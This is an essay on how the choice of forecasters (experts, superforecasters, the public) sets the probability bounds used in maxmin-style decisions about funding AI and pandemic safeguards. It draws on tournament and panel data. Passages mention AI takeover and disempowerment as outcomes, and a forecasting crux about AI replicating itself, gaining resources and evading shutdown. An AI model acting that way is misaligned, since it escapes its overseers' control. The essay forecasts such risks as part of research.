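# Whose Judgments Should Bound the Probability of AI and Pandemic Catastrophe?

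## Why does it matter whose judgments set the bounds?

People who study global catastrophic risk try to estimate the probability of events that have never happened, such as artificial intelligence (AI) taking over human affairs or a pandemic engineered in a laboratory. With no past cases to count, they rely on judgments, which differ widely. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, cites a literature review and a survey of conference participants, each with estimates of extinction risk ranging from around 1% to 50%.

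Suppose an official in a finance ministry must decide now whether to fund a safeguard, such as a team that tests AI models before release or a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The official knows the price, but the safeguard's value depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and the official's advisers disagree about that. The official could calculate the value using one adviser's probability or an average, or could consider a range of probabilities and look for the option that holds up best across it. Somebody has to supply the bounds of that range, its lowest and highest values.

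### Ambiguity and sets of priors

A roulette player knows the odds but not where the ball will land, whereas the official knows neither the outcome nor the odds. Economists call uncertainty about which probability is right "ambiguity". The standard illustration is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red, while urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. Many people do not care which colour they bet on but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B.

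No single probability can produce that pattern. Someone who prefers A to B when betting on black, and also when betting on red, must think each color is less than 50% likely in B, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the pattern by assuming that the bettor knows too little about urn B to settle on one prior, a probability held before seeing further evidence. The bettor instead keeps a set of priors and values each bet by the least favourable one. If the set contains every chance of black from 40% to 60%, a bet on black from urn B is worth $40 at worst, when the chance of black is 40%. A bet on red is also worth $40 at worst, when the chance of black is 60%, while either bet on urn A is worth $50.

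This is maxmin expected utility: find each option's lowest expected value over the set, then take the option whose lowest value is highest. In symbols, let *f* be an option that leads to some outcome in each possible state of the world, *u* the utility of outcomes, and *C* the set of priors. The value of *f* is

*J*(*f*) = min { ∫ *u*(*f*) d*P* : *P* in *C* }

and the decision maker picks the option with the largest *J*. For a single event such as a catastrophe, *C* is just an interval of probabilities running from a lower bound to an upper one.

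Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) prove that anyone whose preferences meet five conditions chooses as if by this rule. Most of the conditions are standard, but two are distinctive. Certainty-independence means that mixing each of two options with the same sure payoff never reverses the preference between them. Uncertainty aversion means that a person who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one, since a mixture can hedge. A sixth condition, that the person prefers some option to another, makes the set *C* unique.

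None of this helps the official decide which probabilities to put in *C*. *C* is whatever set fits a person's choices, and the proof doesn't establish which probabilities a sensible person would include. Gilboa and Schmeidler also mention another reading, in which *C* is the list of possible distributions in a statistical problem and the rule matches the minimax criterion Abraham Wald set out in 1950. An official who builds a range from other people's forecasts is closer to that reading. But statistical problems usually come with a list of candidate distributions, which the official doesn't have for a catastrophe.

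### A safeguard at a price

Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe and *L* the loss if it happens. The safeguard costs *c* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk. The expected value is −*pL* without the safeguard and −*c* − *p*(1 − *r*)*L* with it.

Both expressions get worse as *p* rises, as long as the safeguard removes less than all of the risk. So the least favourable prior is the same for both options, namely the upper bound, *p*max. A maxmin decision maker funds the safeguard when

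−*c* − *p*max(1 − *r*)*L* > −*p*max*L*

which simplifies to *r* × *p*max × *L* > *c*. The lower bound has dropped out. Rearranged, the condition is that *p*max must exceed *c*/(*rL*).

Now suppose the safeguard removes 10% of the risk and costs 0.4% of the loss. The threshold is 0.4% divided by 10%, or 4%. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports two groups' median forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave 2.13%, and AI experts gave 12%. Both figures come from a tournament the institute ran in 2022, which defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If *L* is 1,000 units, the safeguard costs 4, and the arithmetic is as follows.

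| Upper bound | Worst case without safeguard | Worst case with safeguard | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.13% (superforecasters) | −21.3 | −23.2 | Refuse |
| 12% (AI experts) | −120 | −112 | Fund |

The two rows differ only in the source of the upper bound; the safeguard and the official's caution are the same. If the official admits both groups, the experts' 12% becomes the upper bound and the superforecasters' figure has no effect on the choice. The choice of sources matters because, for a safeguard of this kind, adding sources can only push a maxmin decision maker towards funding, and one source with a high enough estimate is enough to do it.

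The choice of whose judgments to use matters only if the safeguard costs between 0.213% and 1.2% of the loss, a range whose upper end is nearly six times its lower end. The official would fund a cheaper safeguard and refuse a more expensive one on either group's number.

The ministry has to decide whether to take money from hospitals, and for that decision the size of *p* matters as well as its rank. Hadshar reports how participants would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, or $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on the problem. Despite their disagreement, both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that superforecasters put nuclear risk first when asked about the $50 billion after the tournament. But each question was about resources already set aside for catastrophic risks, so the answers don't settle whether to take money from hospitals.

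The derivation also treats *r* as known, which is optimistic. Suppose the experts who say 12% also believe that the safeguard would remove only 3% of the risk. The worst case at their probability is then −120 without the safeguard and −120.4 with it, so the official refuses it after all. Hadshar makes the general point that if AI risk is completely intractable, its size doesn't affect what anyone should do. An official who uses a group's probability should probably also use its estimate of how much the safeguard would reduce the risk.

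A rule that looks only at the worst case gives forecasters a reason to report higher probabilities than they believe. According to *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), some scholars consider underestimating such risks a much graver error than overestimating them and want the scoring of forecasts to reflect that. The paper instead recommends keeping forecasts unbiased and accounting for the asymmetry later, when policy-makers set priorities. It argues that if policy-makers ignore a threat to a billion lives until its probability passes some "noticeability threshold", perhaps 1%, researchers should educate them rather than adjust the forecasts. Maxmin strengthens this argument because the official already plans for the highest probability in the set, and so counts the same caution twice if a forecaster has rounded up out of prudence.

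### When the lower bound matters

Plenty of people find maxmin too gloomy. A decision maker can instead weigh each option's worst case against its best case, giving weight α to the worst and 1 − α to the best. Leonid Hurwicz wrote on criteria of this type in 1951, and *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) cites that paper along with later work on what economists now call α-maxmin expected utility. Both of the official's options do best at the lowest *p*, so the condition for funding becomes

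*rL* × [α*p*max + (1 − α)*p*min] > *c*

and the lower bound is back. With bounds of 2.13% and 12%, the official funds the safeguard once α passes about 0.19. If a more sceptical source pulls the lower bound down to nearly zero, α has to reach one third.

The lower bound matters even more if the official acts only when every prior agrees. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* derives this unanimity rule, which goes back to the economist Truman Bewley, and the maxmin rule from the same set of priors. Choosing *f* over *g* is "objectively rational" if *f* does at least as well under each prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if *f*'s minimum across the set is at least as high as *g*'s. The safeguard is better under every prior only if the lower bound is above 4%, and refusal is better under every prior only if the upper bound is below 4%. A range from 2.13% to 12% meets neither condition,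 so an official who treats refusal as the default will refuse, and the most sceptical source in the set can effectively veto the safeguard.

Greaves and MacAskill face this question when they defend spending on the far future against critics who think the probabilities are too vague to express as single numbers. In one of their examples, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, careful spending of $1 billion removes 0.001% of that risk, and the future holds only 10^14 people. The spending then saves 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than they credit to mosquito nets. They reply that no reasonable set of priors contains a probability function with that result, but concede that this is less clear than the claim that nobody should hold such a function as a single best estimate. They may well be right about this combination of assumptions. But Hadshar's table of published figures includes an estimate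 of AI extinction risk by 2120 of 0.0005%, half the probability in their example, so somebody has to decide whether numbers that low fall within the bounds.

So far the official has asked how badly the world might go under each option. Many donors instead ask what difference their own money makes, which for the safeguard is *prL* − *c*. That difference is smallest at the lowest *p*, so a donor who maximises the worst-case difference funds the safeguard only if *r* × *p*min × *L* exceeds *c*. This donor is as cautious as the maxmin official, but the donor's decision depends only on the lower bound of *p*, and at 2.13% the donor refuses. Buchak (2022), in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?*, finds that attitudes to ambiguity can affect whether a donor should back a small, certain benefit or a large one whose probability is small and unknown.

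Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that caution about the difference one makes is hard to reconcile with benevolence, because a benevolent person wants the world to go well and doesn't especially care about being the cause. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* illustrates this with Ellsberg's urns. Someone already stands to win $100 if the ambiguous urn yields a red ball, and may add a bet on black from either urn. Taken alone, the bet on the ambiguous urn has the less certain payoff, but it guarantees the person $100 overall. The ministry seems to be in much the same position, since the population faces an ambiguous risk before the ministry spends anything, and a safeguard that works reduces the worst case. The version of maxmin that depends on the upper bound therefore looks like the right one, at least for a public decision maker.

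Greaves and MacAskill think ambiguity aversion is irrational and call that a fairly widespread consensus, though they name philosophers who defend it. An official who agrees with them will discard the set and use one probability, but that probability also has to come from someone's judgments. If the official takes a weighted average of the two groups' medians, the result passes 4% once the experts get more than about 19% of the weight, the same figure as the α above. The figures match because, with one uncertain probability and two bounds, averaging the groups is the same calculation as weighing the best case against the worst.

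### The outcomes and the four sources

The probabilities in a range have to refer to the same event, and in this field they often don't. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave separate probabilities for catastrophe, as defined above, and extinction, defined as a human population below 5,000. For extinction from AI by 2100, the medians were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Both are below the 4% threshold, but an official couldn't conclude that neither group supports the safeguard, because that threshold was calculated for the loss in the example, not for extinction. If extinction is ten times as bad as that loss, and the safeguard's cost and effect stay the same, the threshold falls to 0.4%, which is below the experts' median and just above the superforecasters'.

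The distinction between catastrophe and extinction matters even more for engineered pathogens than for AI. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.8% that engineered pathogens would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and 0.01% that they would cause extinction, a ratio of 80 to 1. Their ratio for AI was under 6 to 1.

Disempowerment, a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, need not kill anyone. An AI takeover that left everybody alive would count as neither catastrophe nor extinction under the tournament's definitions, so a range built from its medians leaves that danger out. Some surveys ask about disempowerment and extinction in a single question, so their figures are hard to compare with forecasts based on deaths. Forecasts can also change a great deal with the breadth of the outcome and the time horizon. In the Forecasting Research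 Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptical and concerned forecasters differed by roughly 20 percentage points on existential catastrophe. When asked whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%, and few funding thresholds would fall between those figures.

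The bounds could come from four sources. Domain experts are included because they know the subject, whatever their record as forecasters. Superforecasters are included because they were accurate on earlier questions, though the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that this accuracy was over short time horizons. Members of the general public are not selected for knowledge or accuracy, but they would pay for the safeguard and suffer the catastrophe. Published estimates are figures that individual authors have put in print, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120. By existential catastrophe, Ord means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which some people may survive.

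## What happened when experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other?

The 12% and 2.13% estimates that divided the official's advisers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The organisers also hoped that experts' and superforecasters' forecasts would converge after the two groups spent months on each other's best arguments, with money offered for good ones. If the forecasts had converged, the official would have a narrower range and less reason to care whose judgments set its bounds.

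### Recruitment, stages and payments

Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports that 169 forecasters took part. About half were superforecasters and half were subject experts, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers approached many of the superforecasters personally. They looked for experts by writing to people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, biological, nuclear or climate risk, and by asking their contacts to spread the word. About 500 people applied, and research assistants then judged who was an expert in what.

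In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist and one of the organisers, called the participants a convenience sample, representing only people willing to spend four months on the project. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. He thinks some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away, preferring to work on reducing the risks. If so, superforecasters and experts in general may disagree more than the participants did.

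The forecasters first answered alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of argument and revision. Finally, every team saw the other teams' forecasts and reasoning and could update once more. Of the 59 questions, everyone had to answer those about long-run catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on topics like the cost of the largest AI training run.

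Paying for accuracy is easy enough when a question resolves soon. The organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting what they really believe. One common rule of this type charges a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, where *p* is the forecast. Someone who believes the chance is *q* expects to lose

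*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is smallest when *p* = *q*.

Paying forecasters once the outcome is known doesn't work for extinction by 2100, because few people care about a small bonus that far away and nobody could collect it if humanity went extinct. So the organisers asked forecasters for three numbers on each question about existential risk: their own belief, a prediction of what superforecasters would say and a prediction of what experts would say. They paid only for the two predictions. Karger and colleagues had set out this method, reciprocal scoring, in their 2022 paper. It depends on the target group having opinions worth predicting, since anyone paid to guess a random passer-by's opinion might just say 50%.

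Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a test of the method on 1,500 members of the public. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. That is encouraging, but the test used short-run questions, so it can't show that the method makes forecasts of extinction more accurate.

Teammates also voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* pointed out, most of the money rewarded something other than predicting extinction. Forecasters earned no money for the long-run figures that people usually quote from the tournament, which reflect the forecasters' own beliefs.

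### What the groups forecast

The medians at the end of the tournament were as follows. For a particular risk such as AI, "experts" means specialists in that risk.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| AI catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AI extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
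| Nuclear extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

The last row covers asteroid impacts and similar events, which have a long natural record. Karger takes the agreement on these events as evidence that experts don't just inflate every small probability. That seems right, but it doesn't show which group is closer to the truth on AI, which has no such record.

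The superforecasters put the probability of nuclear extinction at 0.074%, about seven times their 0.01% for extinction from engineered pathogens. Toby Ord considers engineered pandemics the greater risk, giving about a 3% chance of an existential catastrophe from them by 2120 and 0.1% for one from nuclear war. His figures aren't strictly comparable with the superforecasters' because they cover a broader outcome and a later deadline. Still, whose judgments to admit may matter even more for pandemics than for AI, since a range from the superforecasters' estimate to Ord's would span a factor of about 300 for engineered pathogens and only 26 for AI.

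Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to assess whether scientific progress does more good than harm, given the dangerous technologies it makes possible. Rodriguez, who had interviewed him, said his results differed a great deal depending on whether he used the experts' or the superforecasters' forecasts.

### How far anyone moved

On AI extinction by 2100, the experts' median fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% in the last, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. The ratio between the medians, which is what matters when multiplying a probability by a loss, fell from 12 to 8. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the groups' forecasts also narrowed somewhat on AI extinction by 2050 and on total extinction, but that overall "there wasn't that much convergence". The change on AI is statistically significant by the usual test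 if the forecasts are treated as independent, but that assumption is hard to justify after months of shared discussion. Karger also thinks news during the tournament may have reassured some experts.

Both medians fell, so the superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts, and all of the convergence came from the experts. In the extinction version of the official's safeguard, the threshold was 0.4%. The superforecasters' median would have justified funding the safeguard at the start of the tournament but not at the end, because it fell by about a tenth of a percentage point. An official shouldn't want the decision to depend on such a small change.

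Dropout makes changes in the median forecasts harder to interpret, because a median can fall when people change their minds or when those with the highest forecasts leave. One reader noted in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger called the dropout a big problem for measuring changes in belief. He is less worried about the final medians, because he thinks the people who left wouldn't have changed their forecasts much.

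During four months of debate, the forecasters who were more worried about AI expected rapid progress, doubted that anyone would work out how to give AI systems human values, and thought people would keep deploying powerful systems regardless. The less worried expected progress to slow, were more hopeful about the technical problem, and thought that regulation or collective restraint would keep risky systems out of use. Some exchanges changed minds, usually when one person pointed out a fact that another had overlooked. Others stalled. For example, an expert would cite Ord's book, and a superforecaster would reply that it was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

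The two groups were much closer on what AI would be able to do. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The dates by which an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers were 2038 and 2050. They disagreed far more about the consequences. Experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

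Karger and his colleagues also compared the third of forecasters most worried about AI with the third least worried. The two groups differed little in what they expected over the next few years, so early events could do little to settle their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that experts and superforecasters were similarly accurate overall on 38 short-run questions that had come due.

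### The spread behind the medians

Individual forecasts differed far more than the two groups' medians did. Across all participants, forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about 0.0001% at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, roughly a 370,000-fold difference. The experts' median was only eight times the superforecasters'.

For the official, a safeguard that removes 10% of the risk is worth up to 0.3% of the loss if the upper bound is the experts' median, and up to 3.7% if it is the 95th percentile. With 169 participants, the higher figure depends on the views of roughly eight people. A donor who looks only at the lowest probability, 0.0001%, would hardly ever find a safeguard worth buying. Bounds drawn from individual forecasts are so wide that a cautious rule approves nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on which bound it uses.

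The statistical confidence intervals are the wrong compromise to use as a set of priors, because they show only how precisely the tournament estimated the median forecast. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the 95% interval around the superforecasters' median was only about twice the lower end. An interval can be that narrow even when individual superforecasters are very unsure or disagree widely.

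People who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risk. Karger sees two possible explanations, which the data can't distinguish. Some people may be too gloomy and others too cheerful. Or the risks may be connected, for example because advances in AI would make it easier to build a pathogen, or because a society that handles one threat badly will handle the others badly too. Either way, an official who includes a group because of its views on AI will probably also get its outlook on pandemics, and shouldn't treat high estimates on both as independent warnings.

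Reciprocal scoring measures how well participants predict one another's forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, and that their own forecasts were particularly extreme only over the long range. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found that participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This doesn't show that the lower probabilities are better, because a person with an unusual opinion who assumes that others share it will score badly even if the opinion is correct.

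### Complaints about the tournament

Several participants thought the tournament had not given persuasion a fair chance. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics and then often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time their memory of the reasoning had faded. This participant's team had a dozen members, most with anonymous usernames. Another participant had never had a mind-changing conversation in a comment thread and wanted throughout the tournament to set up calls instead. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

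Others doubted the participants' expertise. Peter McCluskey, a participant, wrote that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning". The organisers say their expert sample included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, so perhaps he didn't share a team with them. That would still matter, because the tournament was built on small teams. Karger read many of the discussions as they happened. He found some excellent, while others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He now thinks the organisers should have asked fewer questions and given the debates more structure.

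These problems weaken the tournament as a test of whether argument can bring the groups closer to agreement, but they cast less doubt on the median forecasts as a record of what each group believed.

### A second attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023 the organisers tried again, with a format that addressed most of these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to state each other's views fairly and to look together for evidence that would change their minds. The project covered only AI. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The organisers chose 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put it above 10%. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the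 foundation that funded the project.

The work lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31, mostly paid by the hour. Sceptics read essays arguing for concern and could question specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's position. Moderators led about 35 of these calls and stepped in when the online discussion turned combative.

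The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse in which the population stays below one million or annual world output stays below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
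| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were reacting to AI, not because of anything a sceptic had said. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians had started to take notice.

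The organisers picked these people because they disagreed, so 0.12% and 20% are not estimates of what superforecasters and experts in general believe, and an official shouldn't use them as bounds in place of the tournament's medians. The study tested whether long, well-run discussion would shrink a gap of this kind, and the gap barely shrank.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two sides still disagreed. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written for itself. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory shouldn't count for much without real examples. The concerned group said that progress was fast, that nobody knew how to make powerful AI safe, and that companies had reasons to cut corners. Some participants did feel misunderstood,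 and people may be able to summarise an argument without fully understanding it. In response to people who want even more engagement, Karger says he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have resolved the disagreement when 50 to 100 hours did not.

The two groups also disagreed when the question didn't require human extinction. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the groups' median answers were 1% and 32%.

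### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would shift someone's estimate of the risk. They turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of existential catastrophe if it was.

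A crux is useful only if its answer is informative and reasonably likely to go either way. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that AI will soon show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If seeing this happen would raise her estimate to 28%, not seeing it must lower her estimate to 15.7%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues measured the share of a person's uncertainty about the catastrophe that the answer to a crux would remove on average. In this example the share is about 2%, similar to that of the concerned group's better questions.

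These are the median answers on four of the cruxes.

| Question, resolving by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes | Concerned: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
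| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

The question each group found most informative was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would follow superforecasters, and the concerned group would follow safety researchers. The concerned group would also pay some attention to superforecasters, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about safety researchers said that a change of mind among those researchers wouldn't move them at all. An official who asked the two groups which source to believe would find that each mostly recommends its own.

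The question about evaluators was the best anyone found for narrowing the disagreement. The median pair on this question were Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, at 22.9% (both names are aliases). If evaluators found these abilities, Blake would hardly move and Yael would rise to 30.5%, so they would disagree more. If evaluators found nothing by the deadline, Yael would drop to 19.4%. Both thought the second outcome more likely, so on average the gap would shrink by about one percentage point. On the study's measure, which compares forecasts on a logarithmic scale, the answer would remove about 5% of their disagreement.

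Part of the reason is that a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, since a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already contributes the whole 0.1%. Participants considered the cruxes one at a time, so the study doesn't show how several surprises together would change their forecasts. There may also be better questions that nobody thought of. With 22 participants, the ranking of most cruxes is uncertain too.

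The two sides' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a different outcome and deadline. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to deploy the most powerful systems. Few sceptics were complacent, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

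The two groups gave similar forecasts for the wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years, 30% and 40%, but differed greatly on timing. The concerned group put 35% on such an outcome before 2100, 3% on the following century and 1% on the rest of the period. The sceptics' figures were 7.6%, 12% and 20%. On one item, a collapse in well-being by 2100 through human misuse of AI, the sceptics' median of 4% was higher than the concerned group's. The groups' forecasts for the whole set of outcomes before 2100 differ by a factor of less than five, while the same 22 people's forecasts of existential catastrophe by that date differ by a factor of more than 160.

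## How far apart are the groups now?

The estimates the official's advisers disagreed over, 12% and 2.13%, date from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Later surveys have covered more people and a wider range of harms. Experts and superforecasters now give similar answers about harms well short of a catastrophe, and the superforecasters are sometimes more worried.

### The panel and its ninth wave

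Most of the recent like-for-like figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025 and plans to run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of superforecasters, members of the public and 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in the technology industry. Everyone answers the same questions in the same few weeks, and many explain their reasoning in writing. The institute can repeat a question to see whether people have changed their minds. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that it first did so in the eighth wave, with a question from 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040.

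The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and used the tournament's definition of catastrophe. The median expert put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

The panel also forecast the risk under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecast for each scenario.

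| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

In 2022, AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of 5.6. Here one group's answers differ by a factor of five depending on how fast AI is assumed to advance. So the official's assumption about progress matters nearly as much as the choice between experts and superforecasters did in 2022.

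Even assuming rapid progress, LEAP's experts gave estimates below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave. Assuming slow progress, their estimates were close to the superforecasters' 2.13%. The institute asked different people each time, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022. The tournament looked for people who worked on the risks, while LEAP's panel also includes economists and others who may never have studied how AI could kill anyone.

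The institute's summary of the wave gives median forecasts of catastrophe only for the experts, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters' forecasts are still well below theirs, as they were in 2022.

The experts' medians do limit what they can consistently believe about 2100 overall. If each expert's overall probability lies between that person's slow and rapid figures, the group's overall median must lie between 2% and 10%. The official's safeguard was worth funding above 4%, which is inside that range. Suppose slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and the official gave rapid progress a probability *w*. Using the medians as a rough guide, the risk would be

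2% + *w* × (10% − 2%)

which passes 4% once *w* is more than one in four.

LEAP has asked about the likelihood of its scenarios, but people can easily misread the answers. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* noted that the institute had revised its report because it had misdescribed one such question. The question asked panel members to predict other people's judgments, but the report treated the answers as probabilities. The two numbers can differ, because someone who is only 60% sure that progress will be slow might still predict that nearly all the judges will end up calling it slow.

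Recent experience suggests giving more weight to rapid progress than most forecasters did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This doesn't establish that AI will match the best humans at physical work by 2030, which the rapid scenario requires, and LEAP's members may already have allowed for some of the surprise when they answered in mid-2026. But an official who thinks they are still underestimating progress should use a higher overall probability of catastrophe than theirs, even if the official accepts what they say about the danger in each scenario.

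The panel also forecast catastrophe from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the experts' median was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each person, and the median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Medians don't add up exactly, but these figures leave roughly five percentage points for causes other than AI in either case, which suggests that faster progress would raise the total risk almost entirely through AI.

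Some panel members objected to separating AI from other threats, arguing that they are becoming so entangled that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without AI. A pandemic engineered with an AI system's help, for example, could count under either heading. An official who adds a figure for AI to a figure for pandemics may therefore count some deaths twice.

### When superforecasters give the highest figure

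Participants in the ninth wave also forecast a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. If the official used all three groups to set bounds for this event, the superforecasters would set the upper bound and the public the lower one, so leaving out the experts would not change either bound.

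So superforecasters don't always give lower numbers than experts on AI questions. This may be because they rely on how often similar things have happened before. Many accidents have killed 50 people, but none has killed a tenth of humanity. Panel members most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They less often expected it to come from transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

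Both groups also agreed that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a 50% chance it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance it comes by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives about a 16% chance by 2031 for experts and about 18% for superforecasters.

An AI catastrophe would also count as one of these smaller events. The experts gave 62% to the smaller event by 2050 and 2% to a catastrophe, so they seem to think that about one in thirty futures with a smaller event also contains a catastrophe. In their written reasons, panel members disagreed about how likely events were to reach that scale. Some expected early disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

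Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't settle the question, which was about initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models. If the groups still disagree about catastrophe, this may be partly because they disagree about whether such restrictions would work.

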